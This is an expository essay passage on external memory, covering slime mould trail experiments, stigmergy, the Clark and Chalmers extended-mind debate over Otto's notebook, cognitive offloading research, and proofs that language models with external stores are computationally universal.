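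Even a clear pass wouldn't establish how the trail helps the agent. The trail shows where the agent has often been, so it becomes a good route once the agent often reaches the goal. But it may also help as the landmarks do, by making cells easier to tell apart. Researchers could test whether the agent's own past matters by showing it a trail that a different agent was making at the same time. If the agent did just as well, the trail would be serving as a guide regardless of whose past it recorded.

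None of these agents gets any reward for leaving or following a trail, and Martin and colleagues emphasise that the effect arises without intention. The agent has to walk to the goal anyway, and it leaves the trail without taking extra steps. Peshkin and colleagues' cart, by contrast, had to use a step to change its bit, and had to learn that the step was worth taking. Martin and colleagues leave open whether agents can learn to leave useful marks on purpose in a setting like the grid.

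They also acknowledge that their paths carry no information about past actions, because a path doesn't show which way the agent was going. Once such a path covered the cart's whole track, it would look the same on the way out as on the way back, so the cart would still need its bit.

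## A slime mould that avoids its own trail

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* leaves a trail as it moves, much like the learning agents with their fading paths, but nobody designed the trail or the mould's response to it. In its feeding stage it is a yellow mat called a plasmodium, a single cell with millions of nuclei and no neurons. It creeps over damp wood and leaf litter at up to 5 cm an hour and leaves behind a layer of transparent, non-living slime.

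A plasmodium moves by pulsing. Food makes the nearby parts of the cell pulse faster and soften, so fluid flows towards the food. Light and some salts make the nearby parts pulse more slowly and stiffen. Each part affects the rhythm of its neighbours, and the whole cell moves in one direction without any part controlling the rest.

In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) tested whether the slime a plasmodium leaves behind helps it find its way. They took the idea from robotics. A robot that reacts only to its immediate surroundings often gets stuck behind obstacles, and engineers had found that it navigates much better if it can avoid places it has already been.

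### Two arms and a trap

The first experiment used a Y-shaped maze of agar jelly, with the same food at the end of both arms. When one arm had slime on it, 39 of 40 plasmodia took the clean arm. When both arms had slime, the plasmodia showed no preference.

Before the test, a culture of the same laboratory stock had crept over the agar and left the slime there. The plasmodia were therefore avoiding an arm they had never been in, just as the plant robot would drive past a dry plant if a colleague had turned the cup over. The test shows that plasmodia avoid slime, but not that a plasmodium benefits from its own trail.

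Reid and colleagues made a trap by laying a U-shaped sheet of acetate on the agar, between the plasmodium and a well of sugar solution. The sugar spread through the agar beneath the sheet, but a plasmodium would not cross the dry acetate. A plasmodium that followed the sugar into the U had to move away from the sugar to get out.

Half of the 48 plasmodia started on blank agar, and the other half started on agar that other plasmodia had explored for two days and covered with slime. Within the 120-hour limit, 23 of 24 reached the sugar on blank agar, but only 8 of 24 did on coated agar.

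Reid reports in *The brainless slime mould that remembers where its been* that successful plasmodia took an average of 57 hours on blank agar and 75 on coated agar. These averages understate the difference because they leave out the plasmodia that ran out of time. Counting each failure as 120 hours gives averages of about 60 and 105.

The plasmodia on coated agar also spent almost ten times as long going over ground they had already covered. (The philosopher Matthew Sims, in *Memories without brains*, gives the tenfold figure for the time taken to reach the sugar, which is a mistake.)

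### Why coating works better than wiping

If Reid and colleagues had wiped the slime away as the plasmodium laid it, and the plasmodium had then failed to escape, there would have been several possible reasons. Wiping might have disturbed the agar or injured the cell, and it would also have removed any other benefit the slime gives the organism.

Coating the dish with slime avoids this. The plasmodium still leaves slime and can still detect it on contact. On blank agar, slime marks where the plasmodium has been, but on coated agar slime is everywhere, so the plasmodium can't use it to distinguish places it has visited from places it hasn't.

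The coating does not seem to have harmed the plasmodia in some other way, such as by slowing them down or hiding the sugar. Their average speed was about the same on both surfaces. Reid and colleagues also tested 29 plasmodia without the trap, and all but one on each surface reached the sugar, in similar times. Samples this small could miss a slight effect of the coating, but they are unlikely to miss one large enough to keep two thirds of the plasmodia from the sugar. A plasmodium seems to need its trail only when something blocks the direct route.

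The trail also saves a good deal of internal storage. The dish was 8.6 cm across, so a map with one bit for each square millimetre would take about 5,800 bits, and the plasmodium would also have to track its position on the map. With the slime it needs neither the map nor its position, because it can detect by touch whether it has already been to a place when it gets there.

### The case for calling the trail memory

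Sims and Kiverstein (2022), in *Externalized memory in slime mould and the extended (non-neuronal) mind*, argue that the trail is spatial memory and part of the organism's cognitive system. They defend the hypothesis of extended cognition, which holds that things outside the body are sometimes part of the process of thinking. Philosophers have mostly debated this hypothesis using the example of people and their notebooks, but Sims and Kiverstein say that an agent needs neither a central nervous system nor anything that plays the same role as a brain for its cognition to extend beyond its body.

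Sims and Kiverstein compare the slime trail with František Baluška and Michael Levin's general definition of biological memory, in which experience changes an organism's internal structure and that change alters how it later responds to a particular stimulus. The trail has the same function but is outside the organism, and they don't think location alone should disqualify it as memory.

Martin and colleagues list three further requirements. A memory must improve the organism's survival enough to be "worth its weight in terms of long-term fitness benefits", it must be able to change, and some process must select what is relevant.

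The trap experiment supports the claim that the trail is useful, at least in a dish. As evidence of change and selection, Matthew Sims cites a 2013 follow-up experiment, Reid, Beekman and colleagues' *Amoeboid organism uses extracellular secretions to make smart foraging decisions*. Plasmodia crossed slime to reach egg yolk on the far side. Sims takes this to show that the organism can overwrite the memory when it has new information.

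"Overwrite" seems to me the wrong word, because the slime is still there after the plasmodium has crossed it, and there is probably more of it. The yolk changed how strongly the slime deterred the plasmodium. Every move adds to the record, but a plasmodium in these experiments had no way to mark a place as worth visiting again.

### Responding to what is there now

One can also describe all of this without mentioning memory. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* (2023), for instance, refers to the slime as a possible "self-produced cue". On this reading, slime repels a plasmodium just as salt does. The plasmodium responds to the chemical it is touching, regardless of how the chemical got there.

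Reid and colleagues reply that the avoidance is a choice, because it disappears when both arms have slime. But a fixed rule would have the same effect. Suppose that the plasmodium always takes the arm with the higher score, where

$$\text{score} = \text{attraction of the food} - \text{repulsion of the slime}$$

If both arms have slime, the repulsion cancels out. If there is yolk beyond the slime, its attraction can outweigh the repulsion. Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, reports that plasmodia also avoid the slime of another species, *Didymium bahiense*, but prefer it to slime from their own clones. The rule can account for this if the other species' slime repels them less. So the plasmodium weighs several things against each other without needing an internal record of where it has been.

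If the deflationary reading's only objection is that the plasmodium responds to something present, it would exclude internal memory as well. Every agent acts on its present internal state and observation, so the past can affect an action only through something that has lasted until the present. A computer that reads its memory chip responds to electric charges that are there now, and a brain that recalls something depends on its connections as they are now.

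*Physarum* also has the kind of memory that a more careful sceptic could require, a change in the organism itself that makes it respond differently to the same stimulus. In a 2016 experiment that Matthew Sims describes, Romain Boisseau and colleagues repeatedly put quinine, which plasmodia normally avoid, on a bridge between a plasmodium and its food. The plasmodium crossed faster with practice. David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour then found that an untrained plasmodium could acquire a similar tolerance to salt by fusing briefly with a trained one.

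Avoiding slime requires no such change, since a plasmodium can do it without having learned to. The slime is therefore not internal memory, as the careful sceptic says, but Sims and Kiverstein never claimed it was. The coated dishes show that plasmodia with the same internal mechanisms do much worse when the trail carries no information.

Reid and colleagues also conclude that their result strongly supports the theory that organisms left chemical marks before they evolved internal memory. I doubt the support is very strong. The result shows that external memory can work without neurons, which the theory needs. But *Physarum* has both kinds of memory today, so the result doesn't show which came first.

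### Two plasmodia in one dish

If there is only one plasmodium in a dish, any new slime is its own. If there are two, each also avoids the other's trail. Sims and Kiverstein say that the memory belongs to the organism that made the trail if that organism uses it, and to both organisms jointly if another one uses it. In his later essay, Sims says instead that slime becomes a memory only when a plasmodium uses it, and that the memory then belongs to the user.

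Ric Sims (no relation), in *Traces of thinking* (2025), is unconvinced that two plasmodia jointly own the memory in their slime. A plasmodium can't tell its own slime from the other's, so only someone who had watched the whole dish could say whose memory it was. Human memory, which Sims and Kiverstein use as their standard of comparison, does not normally depend on an outside witness. Whether the two plasmodia shared a memory would also depend on whether one happened to run into the other's trail. He would rather stop asking who owns the slime and treat it as part of a system that coordinates foraging.

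Suppose two plasmodia have each independently covered a quarter of the dish. If only one were there, checking a random spot for slime would give 0.81 bits of information about whether it had visited that spot. With both there, the check gives only 0.38 bits about whether a given one has visited. The slime still shows perfectly whether at least one of them has been there, which is usually more useful for finding food, because the food is gone whichever one ate it.

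Newer experiments suggest that slime contains more than a record of visits. According to Reid's review, Briard and colleagues found that plasmodia avoid places where starved or stressed clones have been, but are attracted to those where well-fed clones have been. Masui and colleagues found that a related species, *Physarum rigidum*, can use slime to tell whether another plasmodium comes from nearby or far away, and tends to fuse with the local ones and avoid the others.

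So at least one species can tell something about who made a trail, though it may recognise a neighbour without recognising itself. It is even harder to say whose trail is whose when plasmodia fuse or are cut up. When two plasmodia merge, the new cell has two trails behind it. If someone cuts a plasmodium into pieces, each piece becomes a separate organism within minutes, and all the pieces share the trail made before the cut.

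### Termites and ants

The entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word "stigmergy" in 1959 to explain how termites build. A mound can be more than 6 metres high, yet no termite has a plan of it. Each termite adds a scented chemical, or pheromone, to the pellet it is carrying, and tends to drop the pellet where the scent is already strong. That makes the scent stronger, so other termites drop theirs there too. If two piles are close together, they grow towards each other and form an arch.

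Stigmergy can also involve just one animal. Ric Sims gives the example of *Abispa ephippium*, a solitary wasp that builds a clay nest in stages. The shape of the unfinished nest prompts the next stage, much as a broken egg does for Toast. If an experimenter pokes a hole in the nest when it is almost finished, its shape no longer matches any late stage, and the wasp builds a whole new nest on top of the old one.

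By this standard the slime trail is also stigmergy, although Reid and colleagues do not use the word. Sims and Kiverstein treat the marking of visited places as something different, but Ric Sims thinks the distinction is unnecessary. He would also include a bacterium swimming towards sugar, because its position results from its earlier movements and guides its next movement. That stretches the idea a long way, since almost anything that moves and senses would then count as leaving traces for itself.

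He sees an important difference between termites and plasmodia. If the mound fails, every termite is in danger, and they have evolved to build it together. If one plasmodium fails to find food, there is more left for the other. It therefore makes sense to treat a termite colony as a single system with its own task, but not two plasmodia that happen to share a dish. Plasmodia's attraction to the trails of well-fed clones complicates this a little, because Reid takes it as a hint that plasmodia may sometimes help each other.

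Ants that mark their routes are more like termites in this respect. An ant that has found food leaves pheromone on its way, and other ants follow the trail and strengthen it, whereas a plasmodium avoids the slime it has left. Reid and colleagues describe the network of trails as the colony's collective memory, which saves each forager from having to remember the route. The pheromone evaporates if ants stop reinforcing it, so a route that no longer leads to food fades (Yong, 2012, *Brainless creature solves problems with memories of slime*).

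For example, suppose five ants use a trail every minute, each adding one unit of pheromone, and a tenth of the pheromone evaporates each minute. The trail settles at about 50 units. If the food runs out and the ants stop coming, it falls to half strength in about seven minutes. The strength of the trail shows how busy the route has been lately, but not which ants used it. Five ants making one trip each leave the same trail as one ant making five trips in the same minute. An ant therefore couldn't tell from the trail what it had done itself, but it could follow the trail to the food even on its first trip.

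## A person with a notebook

Otto, an imaginary man in the philosophers' debate about extended cognition, has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) compare him with Inga, whose memory works normally. Both hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto finds the same address in his notebook and walks there too.

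Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto already believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened his notebook, and that the entry in it was part of his mind. This is a much stronger claim than that the notebook helps him, which nobody doubts.

### Why Otto might already believe it

At any given moment, people aren't thinking about most of what they believe. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even while she was thinking about lunch, because the information was in her memory, ready to guide her when she needed it. Clark and Chalmers think this readiness makes stored information a belief. Otto's notebook entry is ready in the same way, so they don't think it should matter that the entry is on paper.

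One could instead say that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street when he reads the entry. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and answers that we could equally say that Inga believes her memory holds the address, consults it, and then forms a belief about the museum. We don't, because the extra step explains nothing. Inga simply uses her memory, and Otto is so used to his notebook that he simply uses that.

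This works for an ordinary day. But Otto can leave his notebook on a bus, whereas Inga never has to go looking for her memory. If he does leave it there, he will ring the bus company, and we can explain the call only by his belief that the notebook contains things he needs.

Clark and Chalmers also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. Otto walks to 53rd Street and Twin Otto walks to 51st. In the agent-environment loop, they start with the same internal state $s$ but different surroundings $e$, so their observations and actions differ once they open their notebooks.

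The comparison rests on a general rule called the parity principle. When a part of the world does something we would readily count as thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the person's thinking. Clark and Chalmers illustrate this with *Tetris*, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. One player turns a shape in her imagination to see whether it fits. Another presses a button that turns it on the screen. A third, in the future, has a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. The implant seems to be part of the third player's thinking. The button does the same job for the second player, so Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat it differently.

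One could also treat internal and external memory alike by placing both outside the mind. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, suggested that long-term memory is in effect an external resource, which the real thinking processes search much as they search the surroundings. On his view, the address Inga remembers is outside her mind too. Clark and Chalmers reply that this would make the mind smaller than most people would accept.

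### What the conditions exclude

If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, we need to know what else could be. Clark and Chalmers list four features of his case that make it a clear one:

| Feature of Otto's notebook | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| It is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | a guidebook that he uses once, or a diary whose owner often says "I don't know" without checking |
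| He can get at the information directly and without difficulty | a fact that someone recovers only after a long struggle or with a therapist's help |
| He automatically accepts what he reads there | most web searches and most other people's opinions |
| He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is there for that reason | a page that he has not read yet |

None of this has to hold perfectly. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower or in the dark, but Inga can't use her memory while she is asleep either. Another person might occasionally qualify too. Clark and Chalmers cite a newspaper report about the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names. His wife Nell, who seldom forgot one, supplied them for him at 36 annual tournaments in a row.

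The fourth feature causes the most trouble. Clark and Chalmers call it "arguable", because people may acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them, and Clark leaves it out of his later list. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, argues that without it, Otto would already believe the correct phone number of everyone in the directory, including people he has never heard of. He can ring directory enquiries at any time, get an answer easily, and accept it without question. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extended cognition* lists this kind of excess, called "cognitive bloat", among the standard objections.

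Keeping the fourth feature avoids the problem, but it would give the head a special status after all, because conscious acceptance happens in Otto's head. The philosopher William Lycan suggested to Rupert that Otto might only need to have caused the record to exist. Rupert answers that a person can create an enormous database with one keystroke and have no idea what is in it. He grants that defenders of the extended mind could accept a special role for the head, since they claim only that *some* parts of the mind are outside it. But the notebook then looks more like a tool the mind uses.

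### Connected to the mind or part of it

Adams and Aizawa argue in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that being causally connected to something is different from being part of it. They open with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. The nerve cells that lead to a muscle make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle. Likewise, Otto may always carry his notebook, use it constantly and trust it completely, but that does not make it part of his memory. They call the mistaken inference the coupling-constitution fallacy.

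They are right about parts and causes in general. It is less clear that Clark and Chalmers make the mistake, because they also claim that the entry does the job of a stored belief. Clark agrees that a notebook on its own doesn't think, but adds that a single neuron doesn't either. Adams and Maher (a different Adams), in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, and Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind against the same charge. But Adams and Maher also think that a close connection isn't enough, and that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what it means.

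Adams and Aizawa argue that the answer depends on what makes any process a thinking process, and they propose two requirements. The first is that the process must involve content that doesn't come from convention. The written words "53rd Street" have their meaning because English speakers use them that way, but nobody had to agree on what Inga's brain states mean. Clark objects that people can think with conventional symbols, such as when they picture the overlapping circles of a Venn diagram. Adams and Aizawa reply that circles on paper get their meaning from convention, but a mental image of the circles could get its meaning in some other way.

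Clark's other example is closer to Otto's case. He imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words, which they later recall and read. We would surely count those pictures as part of a Martian's memory. Adams and Aizawa also admit that it is unclear how much of a thinking process must have non-conventional content, and insist only that some of it must. Otto's reading and reasoning have plenty of such content, so their requirement excludes the notebook only if every stage of the process must meet it separately.

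The second requirement concerns how the process works. Brains and tools process information very differently, which is why nobody can play a DVD with a brain alone. Tools also vary widely, and Adams and Aizawa doubt that one science could cover brains, notebooks and everything else people use. Clark thinks a science of storing, transforming and retrieving information might cover them all, and that the mechanisms inside the brain may be just as varied. That is possible, but as Adams and Aizawa point out, he gives no example of a law that covers both brains and tools.

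Keith Butler, another critic, argues that the brain is special because it always makes the final decision about what a person does. Clark has a stronger reply to this argument, which is that Inga's long-term memory doesn't make her decisions either, so Butler's test would exclude her stored address along with Otto's.

### Effects that notebooks do not have

Rupert cites experiments as evidence that brains and notebooks work differently. In one standard design, people learn pairs of names, such as John and Sally, as married couples. The experimenter then tells them that the couples have all divorced and remarried, and gives them new pairs to learn, such as John and Mary. People learn the new pairs more slowly than the first list, because the old pairs interfere. Someone with a notebook would not have this problem, because she would write down the second list, look up John, and read "Mary".

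Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower found that people remember a pair of words such as "cow" and "ball" better if they make up a sentence containing both than if they read one somebody else wrote. Rupert sees no reason to expect this effect in a notebook, which keeps both kinds of sentence equally well.

He concludes that internal memory and notebooks are different kinds of thing for the purposes of psychology. A definition of "memory" broad enough to include both would explain very little. He prefers the hypothesis of embedded cognition, that thinking depends heavily on things outside the body but takes place inside it. On this view, Otto wanted to see the exhibition, read the address in his notebook, and walked to 53rd Street. This account explains his walk with a smaller change to existing theories.

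Clark replies that he never claimed the two kinds of storage were identical. He cares about how the information guides Otto's reasoning and actions once Otto has it. If we met aliens whose memories were slightly slower than ours, or much less prone to loss, we would not conclude that they had no beliefs. Rowlands, whose argument for extended memory is one of Rupert's targets, says critics have misread the parity principle as a test of how similar an external process is to an internal one.

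These replies show that differences between brains and notebooks don't settle whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind. But Rupert's main complaint was that counting it as part of his mind wouldn't teach psychologists anything more, and the replies don't show that it would.

### Whether external memory is memory

Michaelian (2012), in *Is external memory memory?*, applies Clark and Chalmers's conditions for Otto's notebook to Inga's own memory, and finds that it mostly doesn't meet them. Much of what a brain stores is out of reach at any given moment. People don't automatically accept what comes to mind, because they also judge where it came from and how likely it is to be true. They also remember things they never accepted. Inga may remember a rumour for years without ever having believed it. The only one of the four conditions that her memory meets is constant access.

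Michaelian therefore proposes more realistic criteria:

- The agent always has access to the resource.
- At least some of the information in it is available to the agent in the right conditions.
- The agent decides whether to accept what it retrieves, and trusts at least some of it.
- The resource stores information according to how relevant it is to the agent.

Otto's notebook meets the new criteria too, but Michaelian thinks that even these miss what human memory is for. When people study a list of words such as "bed", "dream" and "pyjamas", they often remember seeing "sleep", which was not on the list. He takes errors like this as a sign that memory builds a new representation each time, partly from stored information, rather than simply bringing back an old one. There is also evidence that remembering the past and imagining the future use the same brain network. A store of fragments that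 people can recombine suits both tasks.

A notebook, by contrast, is for keeping information unchanged. Michaelian concludes that external memory is not a kind of memory, just as fool's gold is not a kind of gold. He acknowledges that claims about what memory is for are somewhat speculative, because psychologists rarely discuss the question directly. He also thinks his conclusion is compatible with the extended mind. If a part of the brain kept perfect records, we would count that as thinking, so by the parity principle a notebook that does the same job can count too.

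A notebook is better than a brain at keeping exact copies, unrelated facts, and things its owner might not need for years. It is worse at bringing up the relevant fact at the right moment, dropping outdated facts, and connecting facts with each other, so people with serious memory loss cannot simply write everything down and carry on as before. Michaelian suggests that philosophers should spend less time on imaginary replacements for memory, like Otto's notebook, and more on how people combine the two kinds of storage.

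### What the notebook adds, whoever owns it

To explain where Otto goes, we need only claim that the notebook adds to his effective memory, not that it is part of his mind. Something he learned can influence what he does later because he wrote it down. Twin Otto shows this, since one different entry in his notebook takes him to a different street. The sheet of paper that Turing's human computer worked on added to that person's effective memory in the same way.

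Adams and Aizawa's objection does not affect this weaker claim, which requires only the right kind of causal connection. Rupert's embedded view includes the claim. Michaelian would not call the notebook memory, but he agrees that it keeps information for Otto to use. More practical objections to the claim are that someone might change the entries or that Otto might not find the right one in time.

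The philosopher Kim Sterelny objects to the idea of the extended mind because other people can tamper with a notebook, whereas the parts of a body have evolved to work together. Clark replies that the notebook counts as part of Otto's mind as long as Otto sees no need to double-check it, and that it would stop counting if he became suspicious.

Trust is a poor test for effective memory, though it may be the right test for belief. Suppose Otto's notebook has a page of yes-or-no entries, such as whether he has paid the rent, and someone reverses half of them at random. If Otto doesn't notice, he will trust the page as much as before, and by Clark's test it will still be part of his mind. But the rent entry is now as likely to be wrong as right, so it carries zero bits of information about whether he paid.

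The time needed to find an entry is also easy to underestimate. If Otto has 200 pages in date order and takes five seconds to check each one, he will need about eight minutes on average to find an entry. With alphabetical order he would need at most 40 seconds, because he could halve the remaining pages with each check and so would check no more than eight.

Clark and Chalmers regard a slow connection as a shallow difference. They imagine Lucy, a friend of Inga's whose brain retrieves memories slowly, and say she still believes what is in her memory. That seems right about belief, but 40 seconds is far too long in a conversation. Rupert points out that people who tried to keep track of a discussion on paper would be leafing through their notes while everyone else waited.

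### Remembering or looking again

People with normal memories also choose between using their heads and using their surroundings. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio timed both in *Tetris*, as Clark and Chalmers report. Turning a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, 200 to select the button and 100 for the turn. Imagining the same turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Players often turned a shape on the screen just to find out whether it would fit, which saved them about 0.7 seconds.

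Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz (1995), in *Memory Representations in Natural Tasks*, studied the choice between remembering and looking again. They asked people to copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen. One area showed the pattern, another held loose blocks, and a third was for the copy. People moved the blocks with a mouse while the researchers tracked their eyes.

Someone who can remember four blocks at a time needs only two looks at the model to copy eight blocks. But people most often looked at the model twice for *each* block, once before picking it up and again before putting it down. They seemed to get the colour from the first look and the position from the second. If there are four possible colours and 16 possible positions, remembering both takes 6 bits. A person who looks twice never has to remember more than 4 bits at once.

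When the researchers moved the model further away, people looked back at it less and relied more on memory. Ballard and colleagues concluded that people avoid using short-term memory when moving their eyes takes less effort. Clark sees the same habit in change blindness, where people watching a film clip fail to notice large changes to the scene. He suggests they remember few details because they rely on the scene to stay the same.

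This leaves open whether people avoid remembering in general or just choose whatever takes less time. Suppose that someone copies eight blocks in batches of $k$. Each look at the model costs $a$ seconds to get to it, plus $ck^2$ seconds to memorise the batch, because larger batches are disproportionately hard. The total time spent on the model is

$$T(k) = \frac{8}{k}\left(a + ck^2\right)$$

which is smallest when $k = \sqrt{a/c}$. If $c$ is a quarter of a second, the best batch is one block when $a$ is also a quarter of a second, two blocks when it is one second, and four when it is four seconds. The formula is only an illustration, but it shows how a person who was just trying to save time would memorise very little when looking is easy and much more when it is slow.

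In *Soft Constraints in Interactive Behavior* (2004), Wayne Gray and Wai-Tat Fu tested what happens when looking up information takes a little more effort. People programmed a simulated video recorder to record television shows. Some could always see the details of the show, while others had to click on a grey box to uncover them. This second group often relied on memory instead of clicking, and made more mistakes. Otto's notebook can likewise be complete and accurate and still go unread because it is in his coat pocket.

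In *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis* (2006), Gray, Fu and two colleagues returned to copying blocks to compare two explanations. If people were protecting their memory, they would look more often to avoid memorising, whereas if they were saving time, they would switch to memory as soon as it became quicker, even by a fraction of a second. The experiments and a computer model both supported the time-saving explanation.

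In *Evidence for the World as an External Memory*, Somai, Schut and Van der Stigchel (2020) used eye movements to measure the same trade-off. When people looked towards the model they were copying, it appeared only after a delay. With longer delays, people looked at the model less often but for longer each time, as we would expect if they were memorising more with each look.

Psychologists now study such behaviour under the name "cognitive offloading". *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), a review by Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, defines it as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task. Examples include tilting one's head to read a rotated page and writing a shopping list.

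People sometimes misjudge when to use reminders. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on reminders for intended tasks. In one kind of experiment, people choose between earning 10 points for each task they remember unaided and earning fewer points for each task they remember with a reminder. Someone who remembers 60% of the tasks unaided and all of them with reminders should choose reminders whenever each task remembered that way earns more than 6 points. On average, people choose reminders more often than they should, partly because they underestimate their own memories.

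Offloading can also leave people remembering less afterwards. *Consequences of Cognitive Offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) reports three experiments on copying patterns, each with 172 people. When looking at the model was harder, people did worse at the copying but remembered the patterns better in a surprise test. In the third experiment, the researchers made some people offload as much as possible. Those of them who knew about the memory test in advance avoided almost all of the loss, so the loss seems to depend on whether people are also trying to learn.

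Storing one thing externally can help a person remember another. In *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (2015), Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone asked people to study one computer file and then a second. People remembered the second file better if they had saved the first before moving on, presumably because the saved material interfered less. The benefit disappeared when they had reason to think the computer might not have saved the file.

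## A language model with a read-write store

Turing's human computer could forget his work after every step, as long as he left himself a note. A language model, which takes in a text and produces a continuation, can work the same way. If a program runs the model afresh for each step, only the text the program passes along carries over. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) uses this arrangement to prove that an existing model with an unlimited store can carry out any computation.

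A language model on its own handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window holds only a limited number of them, such as 4,096. If its weights are fixed and its random choices are turned off, the same input always produces the same output. With 32,000 different tokens, there are about $2^{61,300}$ possible full inputs, a huge but finite number. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a language model with a finite context window is equivalent to a finite-state machine.

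### One step of the simulation

Schuurmans used Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights. The store is a dictionary that holds a piece of text under each name. A short program, the loop, passes text between the model and the dictionary. The next instruction is stored under the name "op", and the loop stops when it finds the word "halt" there.

The system simulates $U_{15,2}$, a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols that Neary and Woods published in 2009. A universal machine can simulate any other Turing machine if given the right starting tape. Each tape cell is a dictionary entry keyed by the cell's number, and the entry "i" holds the position of the head. Each state, from A to O, has its own instruction text.

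Suppose the machine is in state E and its head is at cell 42, which contains a 0. In this state, the machine changes a 0 to a 1, moves right and goes to state A. If it reads a 1, it leaves it unchanged, moves left and goes to state D.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Fetch | The loop takes the text for state E from "op". The text gives the action for a 0, followed by a condition and the action for a 1. |
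| Fill in | The loop looks up "i" and finds 42, then looks up "42" and finds 0. It puts the 0 into the condition, which becomes "if 0==1". |
| Run the model | The condition is false, so the model returns the action for a 0. |
| Store | The loop puts a 1 under "42" and the text for state A under "op", and changes "i" to 43. |

The model never receives the number 42 or the contents of any other cell. Its prompt already contains both possible actions, and it only has to return the right one. The store holds the state under "op", so the model doesn't have to keep track of it.

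### What Schuurmans checked

The Turing machine has 15 states and two symbols, which make 30 combinations, but state F does the same thing with either symbol, so there are only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran the model on each of them with random sampling turned off, and every output was correct. This is enough for a tape of any length, because no other prompt can come up. If the store matches the machine's tape before a step, it also matches afterward, and this holds for every step the machine runs.

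Every prompt begins with worked examples of how to handle conditions. These examples include 13 of the 29 cases with their correct outputs, so the model could copy the answer. In the other 16, including the step from state E, it had to apply the same pattern to a new instruction. The proof depends only on correct outputs, so the examples don't weaken it, but they do show how little the model had to do.

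Even so, Schuurmans found the job hard to set up. Some models failed, and he couldn't get reliable results from instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else". He had to state one action first and then a condition under which another action replaced it. He expected better models to have less trouble.

The simulation also requires every step to be correct. If a model made a mistake in one step out of a million on average, a run of a million steps would have a 37% chance of finishing without a mistake.

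### Where the power comes from

The model contributes a reliable finite controller and the store contributes unlimited memory, like the head and tape of any Turing machine. We could replace the model's 540 billion weights with a printed table of 29 rows, and the system would still be universal. But the system would stop being universal if we limited the store to a fixed number of entries of fixed size, however good the model was.

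The loop also contributes to the computation by finding entries by number and tracking the head's position. Schuurmans restricted the loop's processing to operations a finite-state machine could do, such as matching patterns and adding one, so that it could not be the source of the universality.

Schuurmans proved his result for a real model that Google had already trained, and he programmed it using text alone. Earlier proofs usually used specially chosen network weights, often with unlimited precision.

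The result has much less bearing on useful tasks. To sort a list of names with this system, someone would have to write a sorting program in the code that $U_{15,2}$ uses and put it on the tape. The model's knowledge of language wouldn't help. If each call to the model took a second, a million steps would take more than 11 days. The result also doesn't show that a model can decide for itself what to store, which Peshkin and colleagues' cart had to learn. And a model can do many useful tasks within its context window, without unlimited memory.

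### The model's own output as the tape

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, acknowledge that the loop's text processing did some of the computing, which weakened the earlier result. They therefore dropped the dictionary. A language model normally generates text by adding each new token to the end of the existing text and reading the result. The researchers let this text grow longer than the model's window. The window starts at the beginning and moves along one symbol at a time, while the model adds its output to the end, so the text works as a queue.

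For example, suppose the unread text is *a b c\* d*, where the star marks the position of the Turing machine's head. The model receives two symbols at a time and writes a new version of the first one:

- It receives *a b* and writes *a*.
- It receives *b c\** and writes *b\**.
- It receives *c\* d* and writes *c*.

The unread text is now *d a b\* c*, and the star has moved one place left. Moving it right is much harder, because when the model rewrites a symbol, it can read the next symbol but not the previous one. The solution is to send a fast mark and a slow mark round the queue the other way, working like the hands of a clock. With 100 symbols in the queue, the model needs 200 steps to imitate moving the head one place left, and 980,400 to imitate moving it one place right.

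The full system has 2,027 rules. Schuurmans and colleagues put the whole list in a prompt for Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 and checked that the model applied every rule correctly. Sixteen rules write two symbols, and the rest write one. Without those 16, the queue could never grow, and the system could do only what a Turing machine can do when confined to the cells that held its input.

They also prove that even a 4-gram model, a table that predicts each symbol from the previous three, can imitate any Turing machine in this way.

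In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) reduced the list to 1,857 rules and found a prompt that made a Llama 4 model apply them all. They got the same result from untrained networks with random weights, after training a separate encoder and decoder to translate the symbols. They conclude that training makes a model easier to program but does not give it more computational power. They also argue that a language model's failure at a reasoning task cannot be due to an inherent computational limit. This is true in that some prompt would work, but that prompt might be impossible to find in practice or take far too long to run.

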